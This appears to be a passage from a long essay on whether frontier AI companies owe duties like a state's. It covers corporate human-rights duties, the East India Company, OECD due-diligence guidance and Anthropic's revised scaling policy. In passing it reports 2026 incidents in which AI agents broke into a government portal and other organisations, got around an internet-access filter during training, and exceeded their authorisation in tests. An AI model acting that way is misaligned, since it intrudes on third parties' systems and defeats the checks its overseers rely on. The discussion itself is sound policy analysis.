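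In *Human Rights, the Political View, and Transnational Corporations*, the political philosopher Laura Valentini explains why such a role matters. Bill Gates might be able to give a poor village food, shelter and sanitation, but people would not normally call him a human rights violator if he didn't. They would call the village's own government one if it had the means and did nothing. Valentini argues that the government is different because it claims privileges. It expects its citizens to obey it and outsiders not to interfere, and these privileges are legitimate only if it looks after the people subject to it.

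A company can hold similar privileges in practice. Where the state barely functions, a factory owner may set the rules for most of a worker's day, employ the guards who enforce them and never be inspected. Valentini concludes that such a company owes its workers the duties of a government, but only in the areas it controls, such as working conditions, pollution and security. It need not build schools or spend so much that it goes out of business. Following Karp, she adds that companies that object to these duties can stay out of such places.

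In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), a well-known American case, the Supreme Court considered the duties of a company that ran a town. The Gulf Shipbuilding Corporation owned Chickasaw, near Mobile, Alabama, including its houses, streets and sewers, and paid the deputy sheriff who policed it. Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, was handing out religious literature near the post office. She was told that the company required a permit and that she would not get one. When she refused to leave, the deputy arrested her, and the state courts convicted her of trespass. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the more an owner opens property to the public for his own advantage, the more the public's constitutional rights limit the owner's rights.

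*Marsh* is a narrower precedent than advocates of corporate duties sometimes suggest. The Court only stopped Alabama from punishing someone who had used a company street as people use any other street. It did not order the company to provide anything. Later courts confined the case further. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court said that the function a private entity performs makes it a state actor only if governments have traditionally and exclusively performed that function, and that very few functions qualify. A federal appeals court relied on that test in 2020 when it refused to treat YouTube as a company town.

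Frontier AI companies seldom fit the argument from function either. OpenAI's agent got into an Australian government portal, but it wasn't governing Australians, who owed it no obedience. The general duty to stay out of other people's systems is enough to explain what was wrong. The argument would fit a company that a government hired to decide welfare claims, although the state would then answer for those decisions too. It might also fit a company that decided which countries' hospitals could use its strongest model to find flaws in their software. That company would be rationing protection, which people usually expect governments to do.

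Valentini's test may be too strict for companies that govern people through software rather than employment. In *Transversal Politics of Big Tech* (Monsees, Liebetrau and colleagues, 2023), Swati Srivastava argues that existing ideas of political responsibility do not capture the governing power of technology companies, and that theorists need to rethink who makes up a political constituency. A job applicant rejected by an AI system is subject to a rule that the developer may have helped to make, even if the applicant is neither the developer's employee nor its customer. But if everyone affected by a model counted as the developer's constituent, the duty would become as diffuse as the one Williams objects to.

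### Companies as geopolitical powers

The best-known case for treating technology companies as powers in their own right is "The Technopolar Moment", a 2021 *Foreign Affairs* article by the American political scientist Ian Bremmer. In his summary for GZERO Media, *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, he writes that a few companies control enough of digital space to compete with states for geopolitical influence. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Facebook and Twitter removed President Trump from their platforms, and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a social network that rioters had used. The companies acted on their own, while Congress and the courts did nothing. Bremmer also credits Microsoft with being first to discover the Russian hackers who had entered American government agencies. FireEye actually found them, in December 2020, but it is also a private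 company, so the error doesn't weaken his point overall.

Bremmer acknowledged even then that governments had let this happen. Companies exist under national laws, and their servers, staff and money are all in some state's territory. Two years later, he and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, extended the thesis to AI in *The AI power paradox* (2023). They wanted AI companies to attend international summits and sign agreements on AI, because rules that left them out would fail. They did not want companies to have the rights of states, which speak for their citizens. Suleyman had an obvious interest in including AI companies, though the proposal would also have bound his own.

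Bremmer revised the thesis in 2025. GZERO Media's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* describes a United States where a few technology leaders have gained influence over the government, and a China where the state controls the companies. His clearest example of private power is Elon Musk, whose Starlink terminals kept Ukraine connected after the Russian invasion of 2022. Musk later refused to extend coverage to Crimea for a drone attack on Russian ships. No public authority made that decision, and Bremmer says even the Pentagon could not change Musk's mind. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed it had signed a contract for Starlink services in Ukraine, which gave the US government a more formal say in what the service provided.

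*Oligarchic sovereignty*, a forum by Atal, Taggart and colleagues (2025), includes an essay by Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler that takes nearly the opposite view. They see technology companies as serving the state's strategy. They cite OpenAI's Stargate project, which Sam Altman launched at the White House in January 2025, and link it to the American aim of supplying allied countries with AI. If they are right, the companies' geopolitical influence is mostly a reason to hold the US government responsible.

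Bremmer describes who has influence, which doesn't by itself show that companies have duties. A drug cartel can have plenty of influence without anyone assigning it a role in managing world order. The argument needs a further premise, which Joseph Jarnecki and Gareth Mott, two British researchers on cyber policy, come close to supplying in *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2025). They complain that technology companies pick the privileges of state-like power and leave its responsibilities. Microsoft has an office for dealing with the United Nations, Denmark sent an ambassador to the technology industry, and private companies have collected intelligence and defended networks in Ukraine's war. If companies accept being treated like states, it seems fair to expect them to answer to more people than their shareholders.

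Jarnecki and Mott propose three remedies: membership of international bodies, tougher treaties and national laws, and yearly reports by companies on their international activities. Membership might even include a vote on technical standards. They admit that this would be controversial. It would also give companies another privilege in the hope that duties will follow. Jarnecki and Mott also expect that the present situation will probably continue. Their fairness argument is sound, but it supports duties only in proportion to the privileges a company has taken. OpenAI, for example, has meetings with prime ministers but is not immune from Australian law.

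### The East India Company as a test

If a company could acquire a great power's duties by becoming powerful enough, the English East India Company should have acquired them. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 with a monopoly of English trade with Asia. In 1661 Charles II let it make war and peace with non-Christian rulers, and it later gained the right to mint coins. After its victory at Plassey in 1757 it dominated Bengal, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. By the early nineteenth century its army had more than 200,000 men. Bremmer plays down the comparison because companies like this one worked in physical space and through governments. But the East India Company was much more like a state than any AI company is, because it collected taxes, ran courts and fought wars, and orders from London took months to reach it.

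For years the East India Company collected a government's revenue without taking on a government's obligations. After 1765 the Nawab of Bengal remained formally responsible for public order and criminal justice, while the Company took the revenue he would have needed to pay for them. When famine struck in 1769 and 1770, Company officials gave little relief and kept collecting. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, estimated that a third of the inhabitants had died, a figure historians now dispute. He also reported that the Company had still collected more in 1771 than in 1768. The British government was implicated too, because it had been taking £400,000 a year from the Company since 1767.

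The East India Company could also choose whether to act as a state or as a subject of the Crown. The Nawab of Arcot, a ruler in southern India, sued it in London for an account of the revenue it had collected from his lands. In 1793 the judges dismissed the claim because the two had made a treaty and dealt with each other as independent states, even though the Company was a subject of the Crown in England.

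Parliament took responsibility in stages.

- **1773:** The Company was close to bankruptcy and needed a loan of £1.4 million. The Regulating Act required its directors to show ministers their correspondence on revenue and on civil and military affairs, named a governor-general and council for Bengal, and provided for a royal court in Calcutta.
- **1784:** Pitt's India Act set up a Board of Control, made up of ministers and other privy counsellors, which could change the directors' orders on government and war. The Company kept its trade and most of its appointments.
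- **1813 and 1833:** Parliament ended the Company's monopoly of trade with India, and then its commercial business altogether. It asserted the Crown's sovereignty over the Company's territories and left the Company to govern them in trust.
- **1858:** After the great rebellion of the previous year, the Crown took over the government of India, and a secretary of state answered to Parliament for it.

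Edmund Burke stated the principle behind this in 1783, when he told the House of Commons that political power over other people is "in the strictest sense a trust" and that a trustee must be accountable. He meant that the East India Company owed duties to Indians because of the power it held over them, and that Parliament had to enforce those duties because it had granted the Company its powers. Burke tried for years to apply this principle by prosecuting Warren Hastings, the Company's former governor-general in Bengal, before the House of Lords, which acquitted Hastings in 1795.

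The Company's history supports the claim that a private body can owe duties like a government's, but it gives little reason to hope that such a body will perform them simply because it owes them. The duties gained some force only as the British state, over 85 years, began reading the Company's letters, then directed its policy, and finally replaced it. Even then, the Act of 1858 charged the Company's debts and its shareholders' dividends to the revenues of India, so Indian taxpayers paid for them instead of the British state.

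The East India Company got its public powers from a charter and an emperor's grant, so whoever granted them could take them back. AI companies differ in this respect, since nobody granted OpenAI, for example, the ability to build a model that can break into websites. Burke's argument that a trustee must answer to whoever gave it power doesn't apply neatly to power that a company built for itself, but the idea that the company must answer to the people under that power still applies.

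### Which duties a company could perform

Great powers are usually expected to restrain themselves, communicate in a crisis, notify others of dangers, supply public goods and enforce common rules. A company could take over some of these duties almost entirely, but not others.

Of the duties that states hold, notification is the easiest for a company to take on. Since 1988, an agreement has required Washington and Moscow to give each other at least a day's notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. Only governments could give that notice, because they own the missiles. When an AI agent breaks into a foreign system, its developer is likely to have the relevant logs and may be the first to know. OpenAI could have told Services Australia in August without asking anyone's permission. But a company that reports its own breach has a reason to keep the report short, since every detail may help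 someone sue it. A company can therefore take on the duty to notify, but someone else needs the power to check its reports.

A company could handle part of crisis communication. It could staff a telephone line day and night, which would be better than a public email address for tip-offs, and use it to confirm that an agent attacking a power grid is its own and explain how to block it. But the leaders who set up the Washington–Moscow hotline in 1963 also wanted a way to tell each other what they intended. If an American company's agent got into a Chinese military network, Beijing would want to hear that the US government had not sent it and was not about to take further action, and OpenAI can't give that assurance on the president's behalf.

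A company can restrain its own conduct by canceling a training run or keeping a model off the market. It can't make a rival do the same, and American competition law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output, so a joint slowdown might need the government's approval. A company also can't exercise the kind of restraint Bull had most in mind, that great powers should avoid upsetting the balance between them. If Anthropic delays a model, it can't promise China that the United States won't use the delay to catch up in some other way.

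Companies already supply some public goods. They publish safety research, fix flaws in widely used software and warn one another about hackers, but they can stop whenever they like. By contrast, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, President Reagan promised that civilians everywhere could use GPS for free, and later governments kept that promise with tax money. A company depends on investors who may want their money back. Valentini's limit applies here because a duty to supply public goods can't reasonably require a company to ruin itself.

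Companies mostly can't take over enforcement from states. OpenAI may close a customer's account, as any business may, and this could hurt a customer that depends on its models more than a fine would. But if Anthropic learned that a rival was running a reckless experiment, it could not search the rival's offices, seize its computers or break into its network to stop the run. It could tell the authorities or the press. The East India Company could use force because the Crown had let it, and few people want to repeat that. Valentini also warns that giving companies all of a state's duties would make it harder for states to develop the ability to carry out those duties themselves, which seems a decisive objection in the case of enforcement.

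### What AI companies have taken on

AI companies have made several promises that look like duties of restraint and openness, but outsiders can't easily tell why they made them. States' motives are also hard to judge. In his review of *Special Responsibilities*, Walt points out that the United States and Russia may have cut their nuclear arsenals because they accepted a duty to do so, or because the cuts saved money and steadied their relations. A company's motives matter less to outsiders than whether it will keep a promise once that becomes expensive, and whether anyone else can make it do so.

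At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments published. The companies promised to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. They seem to have accepted a duty, since they addressed the commitments to governments and the public and said in advance what would count as failing. But each company defined its own level and could revise its policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it weakened its pledge to pause.

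OpenAI's first pause of 2026 was chiefly an emergency response to its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company announced on 18 August that it had paused training aimed at deployment for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Another break-in could have brought lawsuits and new regulation, so self-interest alone might have been enough reason to pause. Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer, after its models breached real organisations during tests.

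The next pause went further. OpenAI said in late September that it would halt all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved software tools. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced the decision to 20 September, when an agent in training got around a filter on its internet access and put questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), connected the pause with earlier incidents involving US government websites, which OpenAI had disclosed only hours before. OpenAI may have been responding both to public pressure, as the timing of that disclosure suggests, and to what its own monitoring had found, as the chatbot incident suggests.

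OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and reserved that judgement for itself. States have restrained themselves on similar terms. The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in August 1985 and resumed in February 1987, after the United States had declined to join the moratorium. The Soviet Union kept to the moratorium while it lasted, and broke no obligation to other countries by ending it.

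News broke on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. This is the best evidence from that year's decisions that OpenAI accepts some duty of restraint, because it gave up a product close to launch and no law is known to have forced it to. Still, few businesses would want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back.

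Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made a more systematic proposal on 12 September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate the pace of development, and for global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied three days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

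The call may be self-interested, since a company near the front gains if everybody slows down together, and it came during a summer of embarrassing breaches. But embedded evaluators, unlike a pause, give people outside the company a chance to see what it is doing. In the Medicare case, they could have known about the intrusion from 11 August and asked why nobody had told Australia. The company's terms for admitting them would determine whether they were free to tell Australia themselves. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed a White House accord that provides for outside auditors, but it is voluntary and gives foreign governments no right to see the auditors' findings.

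## The argument that companies owe less than states do

Many people who work on business and human rights would say that AI companies have the duties of a business towards the people it may harm, some of which go beyond the law. They would not see a company as taking on a public role because it pauses a training run or admits outside evaluators. In their view, treating a company as a quasi-state would expect too much of it in some respects and give it too much authority in others.

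### Why the UN gave companies a smaller duty

The UN first considered giving companies duties similar to those of states. In 2003 one of its expert bodies approved draft norms that would have required companies to protect and fulfil human rights, as well as respect them, within their "spheres of activity and influence". Business groups and many governments objected, and in 2004 the UN's Commission on Human Rights declared that the draft had no legal standing. The following year Secretary-General Kofi Annan asked John Ruggie, a Harvard political scientist, to take a fresh look at the problem.

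Ruggie disagreed with the draft's starting point. He argued that companies are specialised economic bodies, not democratic institutions, so their duties should not simply copy those of states. He also worried that if a company's duties grew with its influence, a government could neglect its own duties and wait for public pressure to make the company step in.

His alternative became the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. Under the principles, states must protect people from abuse by others, including companies, by passing laws and by investigating and punishing abuse. Companies must respect human rights, which means they should avoid infringing them and deal with any harm they are involved in. People who suffer abuse should have access to a remedy.

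The company's duty does not depend on what the state does, and it goes beyond obeying national law. This matters for harm abroad, because the Guiding Principles state that human rights law does not generally require states to regulate their companies' activities in other countries. Some UN committees have since read the law more strictly. But even under the Guiding Principles' reading, an American company whose agent shut down a Portuguese hospital would have wronged the patients, whether or not the US government had also wronged them.

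The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights create no new legal obligations. They describe conduct that society expects of businesses of every size, and leave liability mostly to national law. Some countries have since made parts of them compulsory, beginning with France's 2017 law for its largest companies.

### Due diligence inside a company

Companies meet the duty through "human rights due diligence", a management process for finding and dealing with harm to other people. The term is easily confused with the legal duty of due diligence that a state owes its neighbours. A company that plans to train an agent with access to the open internet, for example, would use the process to identify and address harm the agent could cause to others.

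1. **Assess the possible harm.** Before training starts, the company works out whose rights the agent could affect. It consults those people or, if it can't, independent experts. Patients would be on the list, because an agent that wanders into a hospital's network could expose their records or interrupt their treatment.
2. **Act on the findings.** Someone senior gets the responsibility and a budget. If the company itself would cause the harm, it must prevent it. If it would only contribute, it must end its contribution and press the others involved to stop. If its only link is through a supplier or customer, it should use what influence it has and consider ending the relationship if that fails.
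3. **Track the results.** The company checks whether its safeguards work, using evidence from outside as well as its own.
4. **Tell people.** It gives those affected enough information to judge its response.

Under the Guiding Principles, a company that can't address every harm at once should begin with the most severe, judged by how grave they are, how many people they affect and whether they can be remedied. If it finds that it has caused harm, it should help repair it. A company may have a good defence against blame if nobody could have foreseen what its AI agent did, but it still has to help repair the harm.

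### What the OECD asks of AI companies

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, has adapted this process to AI. Its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (OECD, 2026) addresses the firms that develop AI systems, those that supply them with data, computing power or money, and those that use the results.

Several suggestions in the OECD guidance closely fit the events of 2026. Developers should look for risks before releasing a model, including risks from using it inside the company. If they doubt that a model of the planned size would be safe, they could train a smaller one. They should be able to switch off a system that departs from its intended use. When severe harm is happening or significant harm is imminent, the OECD considers it important for the company to stop both development and deployment until it can manage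 the risk. Companies should also share information about incidents with affected communities and governments. The guidance had been public for more than six months when OpenAI emailed Services Australia.

All of this is voluntary, and the OECD presents its practical suggestions as examples, not as a checklist. It calls due diligence "not a standard of perfection, but a standard of improvement". Governments that adhere to the OECD's business guidelines, including those of the United States and Australia, run offices that hear complaints against companies and offer mediation. These offices can't order anyone to pay or even to attend.

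AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), a notice from the Australian office, describes the OECD's guidance as the most comprehensive available on managing AI risk. Campaigners who had lobbied for stronger wording were disappointed. OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* criticizes the final text for failing to identify many of AI's risks to people and the environment, but still calls it useful.

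### What respecting rights leaves out

It is hard to name a person whose human rights the Medicare breach infringed, because OpenAI found no sign that its agent had read anyone's medical records. The Australian government was the injured party, and governments don't hold human rights. Until OpenAI could rule out harm to patients, the duty to respect their privacy gave it a reason to warn the agency. After that, the reason for telling Australia had to come from somewhere else, such as the OECD's broader advice on incidents or ordinary decency towards someone whose property one has entered.

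The gap between what companies and states owe is wider where peace is at stake. An AI agent that spent an hour reading maintenance schedules in a Chinese naval network might infringe nobody's rights and still start a crisis that only governments could settle. A company's responsibility to respect rights also mainly covers its own conduct and that of its business partners, whereas great powers are supposed to deal with dangers they did not create.

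Defenders of narrow duties want states to manage international order, and would be alarmed if a company tried. They therefore don't regard it as a defect that narrow duties leave this task out.

### Deciding without a mandate

Nobody authorised AI companies to decide public questions. *Big Tech's power, political corporate social responsibility and regulation* (Lindman, Makinen and Kasanen, 2023) traces the usual idea of corporate responsibility to a liberal-democratic division of moral labour. Roughly, elected governments make the rules that keep a market society fair, and companies do business within them. A duty to protect the public would require a company to decide whom to protect first, how much danger is acceptable and who should bear the cost. Australians can vote out a government that makes these decisions badly, but they have no such power over OpenAI's board.

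*Sphere transgressions* (Stevens, Kraaijeveld and Sharon, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion by drawing on the political philosopher Michael Walzer. Walzer held that different parts of social life distribute goods by different rules. Medical care should follow need, while money follows free exchange. Injustice arises when success in one part is used to gain control of another. On this account, a technology company may deserve its lead in digital products, but it has no right to turn that lead into power over health or education, where it may lack expertise and is not accountable as public bodies are. Stevens and colleagues add that hospitals, schools and ministries often invite the companies in. Such an invitation does authorise something, but a ministry that buys software has agreed only to use it, not to let the seller set health policy.

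In early 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense disputed the conditions for using advanced AI in defence, including for surveillance and autonomous weapons. This case is harder to classify. Bosoer's *Between retreat and return* treats it as a sign that leading technology companies may increasingly challenge their home state's authority. On the narrow view, a company may refuse work that it believes would involve it in abuse, as any supplier may, but it may not decide for the country what the armed forces can do. That distinction weakens when only two or three companies can supply what the armed forces want, because if all of them refused, the effect would be much the same as a ban.

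Companies lack a public mandate, which is a strong reason not to let them ration protection, police their rivals or speak for a country. But nobody needs public authority to warn a victim or stop their own dangerous experiment, so a company can have a duty to do either without a mandate.

### Rank and its privileges

Critics of quasi-state duties expect companies to seek privileges in return, as the Security Council's permanent members received a veto along with their responsibility for peace. Bosoer recalls that the international relations scholar Susan Strange wrote in the 1990s that firms kept what amounted to embassies in Brussels and Washington. Governments now go to the companies, as the European Union did when it opened an office in Silicon Valley in 2022. This may be sensible diplomacy, but it gives a few firms a kind of attention that a small business or a patient harmed by an AI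 system will never get.

Duties that only a few companies can perform would also give those companies arguments for special treatment. If OpenAI and Anthropic had to keep the whole industry moving at a safe pace, they would need permission to make agreements that competition law restricts. They could ask for a licensing system that would also shut out newcomers, or for a limit on their liability for accidents. Governments might then hesitate to punish a firm they had come to rely on.

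But companies can obtain a state's privileges without taking on its duties. In 2011 a Hong Kong company in the Philip Morris tobacco group used an investment treaty to challenge Australia's law on plain cigarette packaging before international arbitrators. It could bring the claim even though nobody had called Philip Morris a quasi-state. The arbitrators dismissed the claim in 2015 because the group had rearranged its ownership to gain the treaty's protection when the dispute was already foreseeable. Refusing to give AI companies public duties would therefore not be enough to keep privileges from them. Governments would have to judge each privilege separately, and could attach conditions to the ones they grant.

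### Investors and rivals

A company's directors answer to its investors, who may not want to pay for the safety of strangers. This objection is legally weaker for the leading AI companies than for most. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of those its conduct affects. OpenAI's main business took the same form in 2025. But only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balance, so a foreign government without such a stake could not sue if it thought the directors had ignored its citizens.

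Competition is the more serious difficulty, and Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 is the best evidence for it. Its original *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, required stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as saying that this system implicitly required it to pause training temporarily if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

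Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the commitment to act regardless of what rivals did. The company said that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It argued that if one paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy now separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

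Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model powerful enough to fit two years of recent AI progress into one. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions match theirs. Anthropic makes no promise to stop in the hard case between these two, where a careless rival is close behind.

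In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. Tests had often failed to show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. American politics had turned against regulation. Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. The company said it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

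People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. An insider's personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the policy had always included a warning that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A LessWrong commenter on the post quoted an earlier description of such commitments, which promised delay "if needed", and thought it would be odd to read that as depending on what rivals did. Both readings are possible, and an outsider who had relied on the promise could not have enforced either.

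Anthropic had made an unusually public commitment to restraint, and it judged that it could not keep that commitment alone. The episode doesn't show that this judgment was right, because Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, and it stood to gain commercially from the change. Several AI companies, including Anthropic, did pause some of their work on their own later that year, though a few weeks' pause after an accident is a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended halt while rivals catch up.

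States also make their restraint conditional on their rivals' restraint. When the United States left its treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, it accused Russia of cheating, and American officials complained that China had never been bound. But states can negotiate inspections to check on one another, while Anthropic has no way to inspect its rivals. Anthropic concludes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. Competition is therefore a better reason to put the duty of restraint into law than to deny that the duty exists.

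### Whether states still hold the decisive power

Some critics think the quasi-state argument gets the facts wrong. Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, argued in a 2004 article on internet governance that the great powers remained the main actors even where private bodies seemed to be in charge. He argued that governments often let such bodies run technical matters because it suited them, and could choose differently when it didn't. He has been sceptical of Bremmer's "technopolar" thesis for similar reasons. World Politics Review's *Big Tech Won't Run the World* disputes Bremmer's prediction that technology companies would outgrow the control of governments.

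Comparing companies' market values with countries' output can mislead. Bosoer reports that in early 2026 Nvidia, Alphabet, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon were each worth between $2.6 trillion and $4.5 trillion, more than the annual output of many countries. But market value is investors' estimate of all a company's future profits, while output is what a country produces in one year, and neither measures the power to tax, arrest or fight. The companies' position in cloud computing is better evidence of their strength. Bosoer reports that three of them had 65 per cent of the world market in 2024, and that governments run public services on their machines. She still finds no clear sign that the state is retreating, and sees the spread of demands for "digital sovereignty" as a reaction by governments that have noticed their dependence.

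Governments have won several direct confrontations with companies. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the financial company Ant from selling about $34 billion of shares, two days before trading was due to begin and shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. In 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court blocked Elon Musk's social network X for more than five weeks, until the company paid its fines and obeyed the court's orders.

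Drezner's side is more convincing about who holds ultimate power, but its argument is less useful to a country in Australia's position. Brazil could block a service that Brazilians used, but blocking ChatGPT in Australia would not have stopped a training run in the United States. Even if states as a group are still in charge, most of them depend on one or two other states to act.

### Risks that allow no second attempt

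Supporters of wider duties reply that the Guiding Principles suit ordinary business better than catastrophic risk. A clothing company can find out who works in its suppliers' factories, ask them what is wrong, improve conditions over several years and compensate those it has hurt. An AI developer whose model might help someone start a pandemic can't consult everyone at risk, and there may be nobody left who can claim a remedy. Gradual improvement is also not enough, because the developer has to keep such a pandemic from happening even once.

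The narrow view, that companies need only respect rights, demands more than its critics usually allow. The Guiding Principles cover potential as well as actual harm, and give priority to irreversible harm. A company that can't keep the risk of mass death very low is not respecting the right to life, so on a strict reading it must stop. The Principles also don't excuse a company because its rivals are worse, and the OECD adds that one company's responsibility "should not be shifted to others". Read this way, the duty to respect rights is stricter than Anthropic's present policy, which lets the company weigh its own contribution against the risks that other developers' systems already pose. Anthropic promises to admit when the absolute risk is high, but does not promise always to stop.

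Someone must still decide when a risk is low enough. Under the Guiding Principles the company makes the first judgement itself, and Anthropic gives its chief executive and one other officer the final say in most cases. This may be enough for a faulty toaster, since courts and customers will soon correct a bad judgement, but it is much too little for a risk to whole populations. On this point the critics are right that narrow duties need to be backed by a public authority.

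### Companies that help write the rules

A company can't easily claim to be a private business that merely follows the law if it has worked hard to shape that law. In August 2024 Jason Kwon, the OpenAI executive who later apologised to the Australian parliament, wrote to oppose a California bill on frontier AI, arguing that such rules belonged at the federal level. The bill would have required developers to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. The bill would probably not have covered anything as minor as the Medicare breach, but a company that opposes a reporting law weakens any later defence that no law required it to report.

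OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has personally funded a political group that campaigns against strict state AI laws, and Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026.

But lobbying doesn't turn a company into a state. Tobacco firms and farmers' unions lobby too, and few people want them to manage world order. Lobbying does support a more limited duty, already in the Guiding Principles, for a company to keep its lobbying consistent with its professed respect for human rights and not to undermine a state's ability to meet its own obligations. For example, a developer that publicly warns that its technology could be catastrophic should not privately tell legislators that the danger is too speculative to regulate.

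### What both sides accept

People who disagree about quasi-state duties can still agree that any AI company should promptly tell those it has harmed or whose systems its agents have entered. As a benchmark, European data protection law normally gives an organisation 72 hours after discovering a breach of personal data to notify the regulator. OpenAI took 30 days to notify Services Australia.

The company should also be honest in what it discloses, but it doesn't have to be certain. It may share an early finding, as OpenAI did about credentials, if it calls the finding provisional and corrects any error as soon as it learns of it.

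Finally, a company should not obstruct regulators, whether or not it has the responsibilities of a state. It may argue against a rule or challenge it in court, but it may not destroy logs or deceive inspectors. The taxi company Uber violated this duty for several years by using software called Greyball to show false information to officials who were trying to catch its drivers working illegally.

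These duties can conflict with what a government wants. The Australian agency's security chief planned to ask for a veto over publicity. If OpenAI had accepted it, the company could have been entirely candid with the government without informing the public, whose health system it was.

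## The argument for public control, and how much control governments already have

As long as a company and its home state share the duties, each can say that the other should have acted. Advocates of public control want to end this by having the state direct frontier AI, so that whoever answers for a system also controls it. Some want the state to own the companies, while others want it to run its own project, license private firms, or take command in an emergency. Governments already have some of this control, and the events of 2026 showed how uneven it is.

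### The case for public direction

In Open Forum's *Gods and demons*, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a defence think tank, bases the case for public control on legitimacy. He accepts that leaving production to companies and rules to governments works well enough for most products. But AI can write code and may soon help build its own successor, so a small lead could grow until no rival could catch up. Wroe thinks even a handful of companies in that position would have too much power. A democratic state answers to its people, so it can have "legitimacy that a company as we currently think of it cannot".

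US senator Bernie Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that because AI models were trained on humanity's books, journalism, code and conversations, the public should share both the wealth and the decisions. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) focuses more on the danger, calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs can't be trusted with.

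Even some of the people who would lose control partly agree. Sam Altman wrote in early 2026 that it might be better if artificial general intelligence were "a government project". He had just signed a Pentagon contract, as Wroe notes, so he risked little at the time by being open to the idea.

Australia has a simpler reason to favor public control. If American officials had directed OpenAI's training runs, Australia would have known whom to ask about the Medicare breach, as Spain did after American bombs fell on Palomares. But only some forms of public control would make it clear whom to ask.

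### Ownership

Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns the company outright, from "soft" versions such as equity stakes and profit sharing. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill falls between them. The largest AI companies would pay a one-time tax of 50 per cent of their stock, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Seven commissioners would vote the shares. The president would nominate them from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

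President Trump has also talked about taking stakes in AI companies. OpenAI reportedly offered the government a 5 per cent stake, worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation, according to Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). A stake of that size would pay dividends but give little control. A "golden share" can carry a veto even if it is tiny. The business scholar Sung-jae Kim reports in *Why we need a TVA for AI* that some advocates want governments to have one to use when public safety is at risk. The US government took a golden share in US Steel in 2025.

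Public ownership would not by itself make the United States answerable abroad, because owning shares in a company is not enough to make a state legally responsible for the company's conduct. Advocates of public ownership do not promise that it would. Sanders wants the government to use its votes to block decisions that "hurt our citizens", and his commissioners would have no duty to Australians.

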